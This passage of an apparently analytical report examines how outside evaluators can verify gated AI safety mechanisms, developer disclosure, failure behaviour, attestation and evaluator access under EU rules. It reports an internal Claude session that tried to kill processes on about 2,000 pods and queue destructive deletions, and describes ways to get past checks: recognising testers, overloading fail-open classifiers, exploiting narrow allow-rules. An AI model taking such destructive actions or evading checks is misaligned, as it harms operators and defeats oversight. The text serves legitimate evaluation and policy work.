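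Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They had no record of what the providers had changed, so they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them.

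A monitor on one interface can also miss a change on another. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Someone who monitored Grok only through the API could have missed all three.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that some weren't serving the models they advertised. It used Gao and colleagues' test as a second check, including on two sets of harmful requests, but warned that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is faithful. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its factual knowledge. It detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions across 16 endpoints. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model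 with itself, though with so few comparisons the actual rate could be as high as 17%.

These methods differ in what they could reveal about a safety mechanism:

| Method | What it needs | A changed model | A changed safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests scored as answered or blocked | Ordinary access | Detectable if it refuses more or less often | Detectable, but hard to distinguish from a changed model |
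| Comparing samples of text | Trusted or earlier samples | Detectable, except for some small changes | Detectable only if the prompts trigger it |
| Ranking against a local copy | The model's weights | Detectable, except for some small changes | Hidden instructions may be detectable; a classifier only if the prompts trigger it |
| Tracking log probabilities | An API that returns them | Very small changes detectable | Hidden instructions may be detectable; a separate classifier probably not |
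| Knowledge fingerprint | Access to the official model | Substitution detectable | Probably not, because the questions are harmless |

Fallback is an exception because this safety mechanism replaces the model. An evaluator could trigger the safeguard, ask harmless fingerprint questions in the same conversation, and check whether the model had changed without notice. She would need a control conversation with similar earlier messages, because earlier messages also affect the answers.

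### Meta's emergency changes in 2020

Temporary safety measures can complicate even a large randomized study done with the company's help. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Some consenting users got a feed with the newest posts first and were compared with users who kept the normal ranked feed. The chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content. Guess and 16 other academics worked on the project with researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

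Around the start of November 2020, while the experiment was running, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking. They were designed to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to a University College Dublin account of a later critique. Chhandak Bagchi and four other social scientists published that critique in September 2024 as a letter in *Science*, which had also published the study. Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that they objected that the study hadn't accounted for these changes.

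Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy content makes up 6% of a chronological feed, 5% of the ranked feed in normal times and 3% of the ranked feed under the emergency measures. An experiment during the emergency would find that ranking halves exposure to that content, but in an ordinary month ranking would reduce it by only a sixth.

The study's random assignment was still sound. Both groups used Facebook over the same period, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of the effect of replacing the feed as it worked then. The dispute is over whether that feed represents Facebook's usual one. The critique also applies more directly to what people saw than to whether their political attitudes changed.

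The journal's editors also warned, in a *Science* editorial, that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta had cited the paper to support its claim that Facebook doesn't polarize Americans.

Running both groups at the same time protects an experiment from many errors, but it can't show whether the product is in its normal state. Measuring the control group week by week might have revealed a sudden drop in untrustworthy content in early November. An evaluator of an AI product can track her control accounts in the same way and ask the developer whether any temporary measures were active during the test.

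### What a refusal leaves open

A product can show the same refusal message for several reasons. The model may have learned to refuse, or it may be following hidden instructions. A classifier may have blocked the request before it reached the model, or blocked the answer afterwards. The developer may also have restricted the account or the region.

Some observations help narrow the possibilities. An answer that stops halfway and disappears suggests a check on the output. If the same request succeeds through the API but fails in the app, and both use the same model version, the cause is probably in the software or instructions around the model. A stop reason or log entry from the developer would be better evidence than any of these clues.

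An evaluator can easily mistake a mechanism that rarely acts for one that is absent. If it blocks one in 1,000 of her requests, she has an 82% chance of seeing no blocks in 200 requests, and needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sending requests closer to what the mechanism is meant to catch would help, but she has to guess what those are.

A developer could also recognize testers and treat them differently. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider might match requests against known benchmarks, send those to the advertised model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. They present this as a possible attack and don't report catching a provider doing it. The same trick would work with a safety mechanism. A developer could switch it on for well-known test questions or for evaluators' accounts.

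The documented cases don't show an AI developer deliberately evading outside tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, as a precedent for gaming an evaluation. The shadow APIs deceived customers about which model they were buying, but resellers ran them, not the models' developers. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked Chauvin and colleagues' one-token test there. The test still worked on OpenAI's own API, and nothing shows that OpenAI aimed the change at auditors.

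Sending more requests is a poor defense against this kind of manipulation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers, varying the number of queries, the auditor's computing power, and how much access the auditor had to the model's inner workings. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, a task that resembles comparing block rates. But access was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped in the model's response to a different input. The classifiers were far simpler than a commercial chatbot, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over.

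Without that access, an evaluator can make her tests harder to recognize, which is partly why Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations. She can also check whether being a known tester affects the results by having people unconnected to her send the same requests from ordinary accounts. But requests that look like everyday use seldom trigger a safety mechanism, and the requests that do are those a developer could most easily recognize as tests.

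## What developers disclose and what they have reason to withhold

An outside evaluator may need to send hundreds of requests to learn whether a mechanism is on for half of a product's customers. The developer set the flag and could simply tell her. Most developers publish little about their safety mechanisms, though some of their reasons for withholding this information are good.

### What the developers of 30 agents publish

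*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, with 45 fields for each filled in from public documents as of December 31, 2025. Eight of the fields concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing, test results and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). That share was highest for business agents, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

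| What is public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A company safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent | 4 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues count four of 30 agents as having system cards, which is the source of the 13.3% figure that other writers cite. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, which would make the figure 6.7%. They also report finding no information about outside tests for 23 agents and documented tests for three, but they don't explain the other four.

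Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist and "None found" when they found no public information, so "None found" doesn't mean that the developer did nothing. They didn't test the products themselves. They sent their drafts to the companies and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% of the companies responded in any form, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

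A filled field can also contain very little information. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, says that a security firm tested its Breeze agents for weaknesses, but it publishes neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell what the test covered.

### The Claude Code entry

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Its entry describes approval prompts, an optional sandbox and classifiers that scan untrusted content for planted instructions. But four of the fields, those on the risks evaluated, internal results, outside testing and benchmarks, cite the system card for a model, Opus 4.5. Staufer and colleagues had told their annotators that tests of a model alone don't count as tests of an agent unless someone puts them in the context of the agent, so counting all eight fields as filled seems generous.

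The index came out in February 2026. At the end of March, Claude Code's exposed source code revealed an action classifier that a build-time flag could remove, and separate classifier instructions for Anthropic's staff. Someone who had read every public document in February could not have known about either, or known which of Claude Code's protections Anthropic could change for a single account.

Calling the entry wrong would be unfair, because the source is three months newer than the index's cutoff date. Anthropic announced auto mode only in March, so some of these mechanisms may not have existed in December. The larger problem is that none of the 45 fields covers whether a guardrail differs between accounts, or between staff and customers, so a developer could fill in every field without mentioning a gate.

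Anthropic's technical post on auto mode, published in March, also doesn't mention a staff version of the classifier's instructions, so readers had no reason to ask about one. Anthropic explains in the post that the instructions consist of a fixed template, "the same for everyone", and three slots for trusted infrastructure, blocked actions and exceptions. That may be consistent with the staff template in the source, if the staff version only fills the slots differently.

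### Telling attackers where to look

Developers have a serious reason to keep some details private because attackers can use them. Someone who has a classifier's exact rules and thresholds can test attacks on a copy until one gets through, before trying it on a real target.

Anthropic's practice suggests that the risk of helping attackers justifies less secrecy than it seems to. Any user can print auto mode's built-in rules, and the company has published what the classifier can see and its most common kind of mistake, reading a vague request as consent. Anthropic also says it tried to correct this mistake by rewording the instructions and found no fix that didn't "cost more than it gains". Disclosing that a mechanism exists, who has it and which kinds of action it examines would usually help an attacker less than these details do.

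Auto mode may be a favorable case for disclosure, because its classifier is a model that interprets rules written in ordinary prose. A filter that searches for fixed patterns would probably lose more of its effectiveness if its developer published the patterns. The developer could still disclose that the filter exists and who has it.

The staff-only shell classifier in Claude Code shows how little a developer might need to disclose. Anthropic could have said that it was testing a classifier on its staff that approves routine commands to reduce the number of approval prompts. If that is what the classifier did, those facts would have answered the claim that staff had a protective layer customers lacked, and they would probably have been of little use to an attacker.

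Coverage is harder to disclose safely because describing what a mechanism examines also reveals what it skips. For example, if a user has a narrow rule that allows `npm test`, Claude Code runs matching commands in auto mode without checking them with the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through. An attacker who reads that warning can plant an instruction to run a command that matches the rule.

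In this case Anthropic could disclose the gap along with a remedy, a setting called `autoMode.classifyAllShell` that suspends these rules so that nearly every shell command goes to the classifier. Customers who didn't know about the gap would have no reason to use the setting.

Tern's developer has a worse problem, because its command checker skips scripts and customers can't get the script reader. Publishing this would show attackers where to put a dangerous command, but keeping it secret would leave customers running scripts in hands-off mode in the belief that something checks them. Software vulnerabilities are usually fixed before the details are published, which would suit Tern if the fix were a few weeks away. If it were a year away, customers would need at least a warning to approve scripts by hand, even though attackers could infer the gap from the warning.

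How much an attacker gains also depends on whom the mechanism is meant to stop. Auto mode protects the user, mostly from the agent's mistakes and from instructions a third party has planted. That third party usually can't choose which accounts read the planted text, so it gains little from learning that half of all accounts have a protection.

Disclosing where a safeguard against misuse is active can help attackers avoid it, because the attacker may be a customer. Suppose a developer switches on a classifier for biology requests for a random half of its accounts. A person who knows this can open five accounts and have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) that at least one lacks the classifier. The developer therefore has good reason not to publish the share of accounts covered or the list of regions without the safeguard. It could still give this information to an evaluator who agrees to keep it confidential.

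Staufer and colleagues faced a similar problem because their table of missing safeguards could direct attackers to the weakest products. They published it because all the information was already public and they judged that customers and policymakers would benefit more than attackers. A developer that reveals a gap for the first time can't argue that the information was already public.

### False alarms, staff trials and cost

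Developers also hold mechanisms back because they aren't ready. In a Claude Code session with 200 reviewed actions, auto mode's fast first stage would produce about 17 false alarms if used by itself, while the full classifier produces about one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so with only the first stage, false alarms alone could stop a long session. The user might well then switch to the mode that bypasses permission checks.

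This is a good reason to withhold an unfinished classifier from customers, but not a reason to hide that it exists. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview, and customers could judge for themselves what that meant.

Trying a mechanism on staff first is also sensible. Employees can explain what they asked for, which makes it easier to label an action as dangerous or harmless. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, such as uploading an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. The company also suffers the consequences of errors during such a trial. In one internal session, according to Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

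The argument for a staff trial gets weaker the longer the trial lasts. A one-month trial makes customers wait for a test to finish, but a developer that keeps one running for two years has decided that its staff should have a protection its customers don't. Publishing the start date and expected end date would let outsiders tell a temporary test from a lasting policy without revealing how the mechanism works.

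Developers can openly explain that they limit a mechanism because it is slow or expensive. Anthropic says it exempts edits inside the project folder partly to avoid delaying routine coding. At first, customers also paid for the extra tokens the classifier used. In August, Anthropic stopped charging for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and said it planned to do the same for its other customers. A developer that limits a check to one plan because of its cost can say so without helping anyone get past it.

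### Precise promises

A company's lawyers could reasonably prefer vague statements about its safeguards, because these are hard to prove false. Almost nothing that happens to a customer will contradict a claim that the company "uses advanced safeguards". But if the company writes that a classifier reviews every shell command, one account with the classifier's flag off makes the statement untrue, and a customer who loses a database may quote it in court.

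Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what they promise. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users not to substitute it for review on sensitive operations. Developers can also attach a version and a date to a claim, so that it describes one release instead of making an open-ended promise. For example, the statement "In version 4.2, on June 1, the checker was on for all Business accounts" stays true after the flag changes.

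Customers may still read a dated statement as a description of the present, and somebody has to keep it up to date. A developer that changes a runtime flag every week would have to choose between updating the statement often and making a rougher claim, such as "between a quarter and a half of accounts in June". An evaluator would still learn far more from the rougher claim than from one account.

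### When a mechanism fails

Even a developer that describes its safety mechanisms in detail may leave out what happens when one fails. A classifier, for example, can be missing, time out or return an answer the program can't read. Engineers say the program "fails open" if it then lets the action go ahead and "fails closed" if it blocks the action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI4S*, give an unusually complete account of this. OpenAI4S is an open-source agent for scientific research, built mainly at Peking University and not by OpenAI. It writes and runs code for tasks such as designing proteins. Their paper includes a table of the agent's safety controls, and the supplement adds more detail:

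| Control | Default | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On where the computer supports it | Code runs with a visible notice of reduced protection; a stricter setting refuses to start |
| Code screening | Fixed patterns; a model is optional | An unreadable verdict blocks the code; a missing model or failed call allows it |
| List of websites the host program may contact | Off | No limit applies until someone turns the list on |
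| Biosecurity screening | On, but calls a model only after a keyword match | An unreadable verdict counts as ESCALATE; a missing model or failed call allows the code |

In the biosecurity screening, the model can answer ALLOW, ESCALATE or BLOCK. Zhang and colleagues explain that ESCALATE is only advice and that the code runs without waiting for a human decision. An outside evaluator who had only the three labels would probably assume that ESCALATE brings in a person, and could easily have recorded it as a dangerous action stopped.

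Tern's error rates can show how much failure behavior matters. Its checker misses 20% of the dangerous commands it examines and blocks 4% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 5% of calls to the checker fail at random:

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fails open | 0.95 × 80% = 76% | 0.95 × 4% = 3.8% |
| Fails closed | 5% + 76% = 81% | 5% + 3.8% = 8.8% |

Failing closed stops somewhat more danger but more than doubles the false alarms, so a developer might choose to fail open. This tradeoff assumes that failures are random. An attacker who can overload the checker or cut its connection can make nearly every call fail, and a checker that fails open then stops almost nothing. The same is true on a machine where nobody has set up the model.

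Other developers have chosen to fail closed. *Auto Mode*, a documentation page for the coding agent Qwen Code, explains that the program blocks an action if its classifier is unreachable, times out or returns an unreadable answer. Claude Code does the same, but according to Anthropic, the program's list of recently denied actions omits these denials, so a customer who counts failures from that list would miss them.

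Zhang and colleagues give no miss rate or false alarm rate for any of OpenAI4S's safety controls. They describe the code as of September 8, 2026, and say that their experiments used a different version and configuration, so a reader can't tell which controls were on during the reported work. Publishing the keyword match also reveals a gap in coverage, because a request that avoids the keywords never reaches the screening model.

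This project lost little by publishing its table, however, because anyone can find the keywords in the source code, and people who install the program can turn the screening off. A company with a closed product gives up more when it publishes such a table. Outsiders can also check every row of the OpenAI4S table against the code, whereas they would have to take most of a closed product's table on trust.

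### A one-page record for each mechanism

A developer could put the most useful facts about a mechanism on one page. The page would state its purpose, what it examines, the builds and modes that include it, its default state, the share of users it covers, how it behaves when it fails, its last change, and its test results with the configuration tested. It wouldn't need to include rules, thresholds or examples of successful attacks.

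One record per mechanism works better than one per product, because different companies may control different parts of a product. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company selling an agent builder can't foresee how its customers will use it, and those customers can't inspect the underlying model. Each company could fill in the records for the mechanisms it can switch on and off.

Auto mode in Claude Code is a good test of the format because Anthropic has published so much about it. The answers below come from Anthropic's permission modes documentation, configuration guide, March engineering post and August announcement. In the last column, "none found" has the meaning Staufer and colleagues give it.

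| Field | Public answer, November 2026 | What public sources leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Reviews actions in place of a person. Skips file reads, edits inside the project, commands that a narrow rule allows, and recognized deletions of critical folders, which have their own check | Share of dangerous actions examined in ordinary use: none found |
| Builds and modes | Auto mode, and by default shell commands in plan mode | Whether staff still have separate instructions: none found |
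| Default state | Starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283, with exceptions | When, and for how many accounts, Anthropic has turned it off from its servers: none found |
| Share of users covered | In August, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed | Share of sessions in auto mode, and share that the server reviews: none found |
| Behavior on failure | Denies the action if there is no verdict. Starts in Manual if auto mode is unavailable. After repeated blocks, asks the user or ends an automated run | How often the classifier fails to give a verdict: none found |
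| Last change | Version numbers for many changes to the program | Dates of changes to the classifier on the server: none found |
| Test results | Several miss rates from March and August, and a false alarm rate from March | Program version for most of the tests, and the classifier's model in the August tests: none found |

The blanks in the last row are probably the easiest to fill. In March, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, so the published 17% miss rate applies to that model. By November, the default was Sonnet 5, and since version 2.1.302 customers have been able to choose another model. Anthropic didn't say in its August announcement which model reviewed the actions in any of the tests. Customers therefore can't tell whether any of the published rates applies to the classifier they have now. Anthropic could name the model and version in one line, and it's hard to think of an attack that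 would depend on knowing them.

The share of users covered matters more and is harder to state. Customers can turn auto mode off, bypass it or write rules that exempt commands from it. Anthropic says that in June almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule of their own for shell commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but obeys narrow ones, so coverage varies between users even when the same flags are on. Customers can also weaken the classifier by accident. Anthropic warns that if they write their own list of absolute prohibitions and leave out the entry `"$defaults"`, they lose the built-in rule against leaking data.

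Anthropic could still publish the share of sessions that start in auto mode, as it did for sessions that bypass the checks. Outsiders could use that figure as g in the formula for the share of harm stopped, and it would do little to help an attacker.

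## Access for outside evaluators and what the law requires

A complete disclosure record can still contain a false entry, whether by mistake or on purpose. To check it, an outside evaluator usually needs more access than an ordinary account provides, and developers have reasons to give as little as possible. Most of the access evaluators get comes from private contracts, and the law has only begun to define what developers must provide.

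### What each kind of access proves

Tern's command checker runs for staff, for all Business accounts and for one Personal account in ten. Suppose the company agrees to help the researcher. It could offer her six kinds of access:

| Access | What it can establish | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Whether the checker is active for that account on that day | Everything about other accounts |
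| An account with flags she chooses | How often the checker is right in each setting | That customers' accounts behave the same way with those flags |
| A switch for each safeguard | What each safeguard contributes | That the switch turns off that safeguard and nothing else |
| The log of flag settings | Who has the checker, and since when | That the log is complete |
| Source and build records | Which builds contain the checker, and what it examines | That the company ships those builds |
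| Staff interviews | Why a gate exists and how long it will last | The staff's memory and candor |

An account with chosen flags lets the researcher test the checker, which her own account lacks. But the company's engineers set up this special account, and it might differ from a customer's in ways she can't see. To look for such differences, she can open a second Personal account without telling the company and compare it with the special account when the special account's flags are set to match.

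Safeguard switches let an outside evaluator run the same tasks with and without a safety mechanism. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without its guardrails. Comparing two such versions shows the combined effect of the missing safeguards, but an evaluator needs a separate switch for each safeguard to distinguish the effect of a classifier from that of a monitor.

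The log of flag settings gives the researcher the information that is hardest to get by testing. One entry, such as "on for 10% of Personal accounts since June 3", could replace tests that take dozens of accounts and thousands of requests. She can also check the log against accounts the company doesn't know are hers. She opens 20, records which ones block a test deletion, and only then asks for their entries. If the log is wrong about one account in ten, she has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of catching at least one error.

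Build records give the value of each build-time flag in each build, information Liu and colleagues did not have when they read Claude Code's leaked source. With Tern's source and build records, the researcher would learn that the script reader exists and that only staff have it.

Interviews can turn up mechanisms that nobody thought to ask about, and can reveal a gate's purpose, which is rarely clear from source code. An Anthropic engineer, for example, could probably explain quickly why staff had their own classifier template in March. But staff can misremember, or hold back if they fear for their jobs, so an evaluator should check what they say against the logs or the code. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, has a similar rule. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo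 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Proving that the examined build is the served build

Suppose the researcher reads Tern's source, tests the checker and finds that it works well. Customers may still be running something else, perhaps only because someone left a flag off when packaging the release. For the program on the customer's computer, the company could rule this out in five steps:

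1. The researcher examines the source and the build-time flags for the public build.
2. She compiles the program with the company's tools. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same file, her file matches the company's exactly.
3. She calculates the file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.
4. The company signs the hash and publishes it in a log that nobody can secretly edit.
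5. Each customer's installer calculates the hash of the file it received and rejects any file that isn't in the log.

The signature shows only that the file came from the company, not which source code went into it. The company doesn't have to publish its source, because the researcher can work with it on the company's premises. But two customers with identical files can have different runtime flags, so the company would also need to sign and log the flag values.

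A researcher can't calculate the hash of software on a company's server, so the server's hardware has to do it for her. This is called remote attestation:

1. The server runs the model and the checker in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware designed so that even the machine's owner can't alter what runs there.
2. The hardware calculates the hash of the software as it loads.
3. The researcher sends a random number. The hardware signs the number and the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Because the number is new, the company can't reuse an old answer.
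4. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the build she examined.
5. She encrypts her requests so that only that enclave can read them.

If all five steps succeed, she knows which software handled her requests. The company could still send other customers to other servers, so each customer's program would have to make the same check. The hash must also cover the settings, or the company could load the approved checker and then turn it off with a runtime flag. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, even though researchers have broken secure enclaves before.

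Since 2024, Apple devices have sent AI requests to the company's Private Cloud Compute servers only after checking that the server's software appears in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple designed the system to protect users' privacy, but a similar one could show which classifier was running.

The companies with the most capable models seem to be further from offering attestation of what customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure enclaves for an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets, but it covered only small systems that weren't in production. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI listed source code, model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and monitoring systems among the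 things its outside assessors may receive. The list didn't include attestation of what customers get.

Until developers offer attestation, evaluators can compare how the build they examined and the public product behave. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. As with the tests for substituted models, evaluators would have to include commands that the checker should block in the comparison.

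### Three access levels and four assurance levels

Two papers from January 2026 give names to different amounts of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each including everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Access to safety mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training, and the model's raw reasoning | Turning input and output classifiers on or off; a list of mitigations; the design and performance of filters |
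| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data; log probabilities | Seeing how the classifiers respond to each request and answer |
| AL3 | The model's internal activations, and more ways to train it | Testing classifiers separately from the model; their thresholds; the rules for employees' access |

AL1 gives more than the "minimal information" that Charnock and colleagues describe. It includes the design and performance of filters, which they class as "substantial" on their own scale of disclosure.

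The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. In practice, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluators didn't see.

An evaluator who wants to measure a gated mechanism needs AL1, which includes the switch. But none of the three levels includes flag values by account or by build. The researcher could have AL3 access to Tern, study every number inside the model, and never learn that nine in ten Personal customers run without the checker. Charnock and colleagues designed the scheme for finding out what dangerous things a model can do, so this omission isn't really a fault.

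Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The last column below applies their descriptions to Tern:

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What an audit could establish about Tern's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | How well it works in the version tested, with the company's word for who has it |
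| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Who has it, from sampled records and interviews |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | When its settings change, from continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Who has it, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4, which relies on hardware attestation, infeasible. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they know the subject well but may also benefit if audits become standard.

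This scheme deals with gates more directly. It is meant to prevent, among other errors, configuration drift, in which an audit stops describing the product because someone has changed a setting. The examples include replacing a safety classifier and changing which model answers some users. Brundage and colleagues also warn that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product, so a good result for one can be misleading about the other.

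Their remedy is a certificate that names the model version and safety configuration it covers and lapses when either changes materially. If Tern's company changes a flag every week, the certificate could lapse every week, unless the auditor and the company agree beforehand on which changes matter. A reasonable rule would count turning the checker off for any group of customers, but not moving a button. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on such rules yet.

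Both schemes offer a great deal that an evaluator doesn't need for questions about gating, such as a model's activations, which can't show her which accounts have a checker. A read-only view of the flag settings, with customers' names removed, could let her find out in an afternoon, at far less risk to the developer's secrets.

### What the November papers add

Goyal and colleagues also tested how well an auditor could detect lies by four openly available language models. Access to one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of a model's calculations, improved detection a lot, but access to more layers added little. For kinds of lies that weren't in the detector's training data, extra access sometimes didn't help, though extra computing power did.

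Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate with developers, accepting less access in return for more queries or computing power. This trade could work for measuring a checker's miss rate, but it can't work for finding a mechanism that exists only in the internal build.

An evaluator also needs to know that her access will last. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, funding and model access that the test depends on. They studied documents from 12 African evaluation projects and from three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control its resources had partial independence at most. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan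 researchers wrote new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there's no record that they ran any models.

The study relies on documented roles, so it can't show that dependence changed any particular finding. But in Tern's case, if the company can close the researcher's special account whenever it likes, she has a reason to soften her report, even if the company never threatens her. An agreement that guarantees her access for a year and covers later versions would reduce that pressure.

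### Developers' objections

Developers mainly object that evaluators might leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with access to a safety classifier learns how to get past it, and that even log probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Supervising evaluators takes staff time too.

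Companies in other industries limit similar risks by giving auditors temporary accounts, restricting each auditor to the files needed for the job, recording what the auditor opens, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Evaluators have procedures too; METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organization. These measures make a leak less likely, but evaluators still remember what they have read.

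The harder disputes are about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, 2026. The discussions also covered having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It had been stricter in June, when its communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

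Developers have a fair claim to redact some technical details. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. A classifier's threshold might well be both. The trade-secret argument is weak for a statement like "the checker is off for most Personal accounts", which reveals almost nothing about how to build a checker. If attackers could exploit that information, the company could ask for a delay while it fixed the problem.

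### Safe harbor for good-faith testers

Many evaluators have no agreement with the developer and may have to break the product's terms to do their work, for instance by opening many accounts or sending requests that look like attacks. Adan and colleagues note that such researchers risk losing access or facing legal threats. A safe harbor is a promise, by a developer or in law, that testers who follow certain rules won't be punished for their testing. A promise not to sue may not be enough, because the developer could still close a researcher's accounts and stop her from finishing her test.

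Brundage and colleagues favor narrow safe harbors that apply only if auditors follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which a test harms someone and nobody is responsible. Conditions also help address developers' reasonable concern that attackers will claim to be testers, since a tester who takes customers' data or sells what she finds would lose her protection.

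The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a safe harbor for outside evaluators who get access from its signatories. A signatory promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they follow rules such as not disrupting the model's availability or accessing confidential user data. The signatory can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The safe harbor doesn't cover everyone who buys an account.

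Safe harbors can interfere with tests of gated mechanisms if they require a researcher to register her accounts with the developer in advance, because the developer can then recognize those accounts and treat them differently. She could instead give the list of accounts to a third party, who would reveal it only after the test or if the developer moved to close an account. She would then get the same version of the product as an ordinary customer and could still prove to the developer that she had planned a test.

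### European law

The Code goes further than most rules on outside evaluation. For the most capable general-purpose models, it asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Charnock and colleagues think their three levels match the Code's standards, which would make AL1 the minimum a signatory could offer. They base this on several provisions. Under the Code, evaluators should assess whether mitigations work as planned and whether someone could get around them, which is hard to do without details of the mitigations. The Code also describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For models already on the market, signatories should also give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code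 leaves room for other readings.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

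These rules only partly cover the deployed configuration. Testing mitigations means testing some of the software around the model, and source code could reveal a build-time flag. But the Code and the Commission's power to evaluate both apply to the model. Tern's developer could probably give an evaluator a version with the checker on, and answer every question about the model, without saying how many customers have the checker. The Commission could ask for that figure if it had a reason to, so outsiders who find a gap should report it.

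### American state laws

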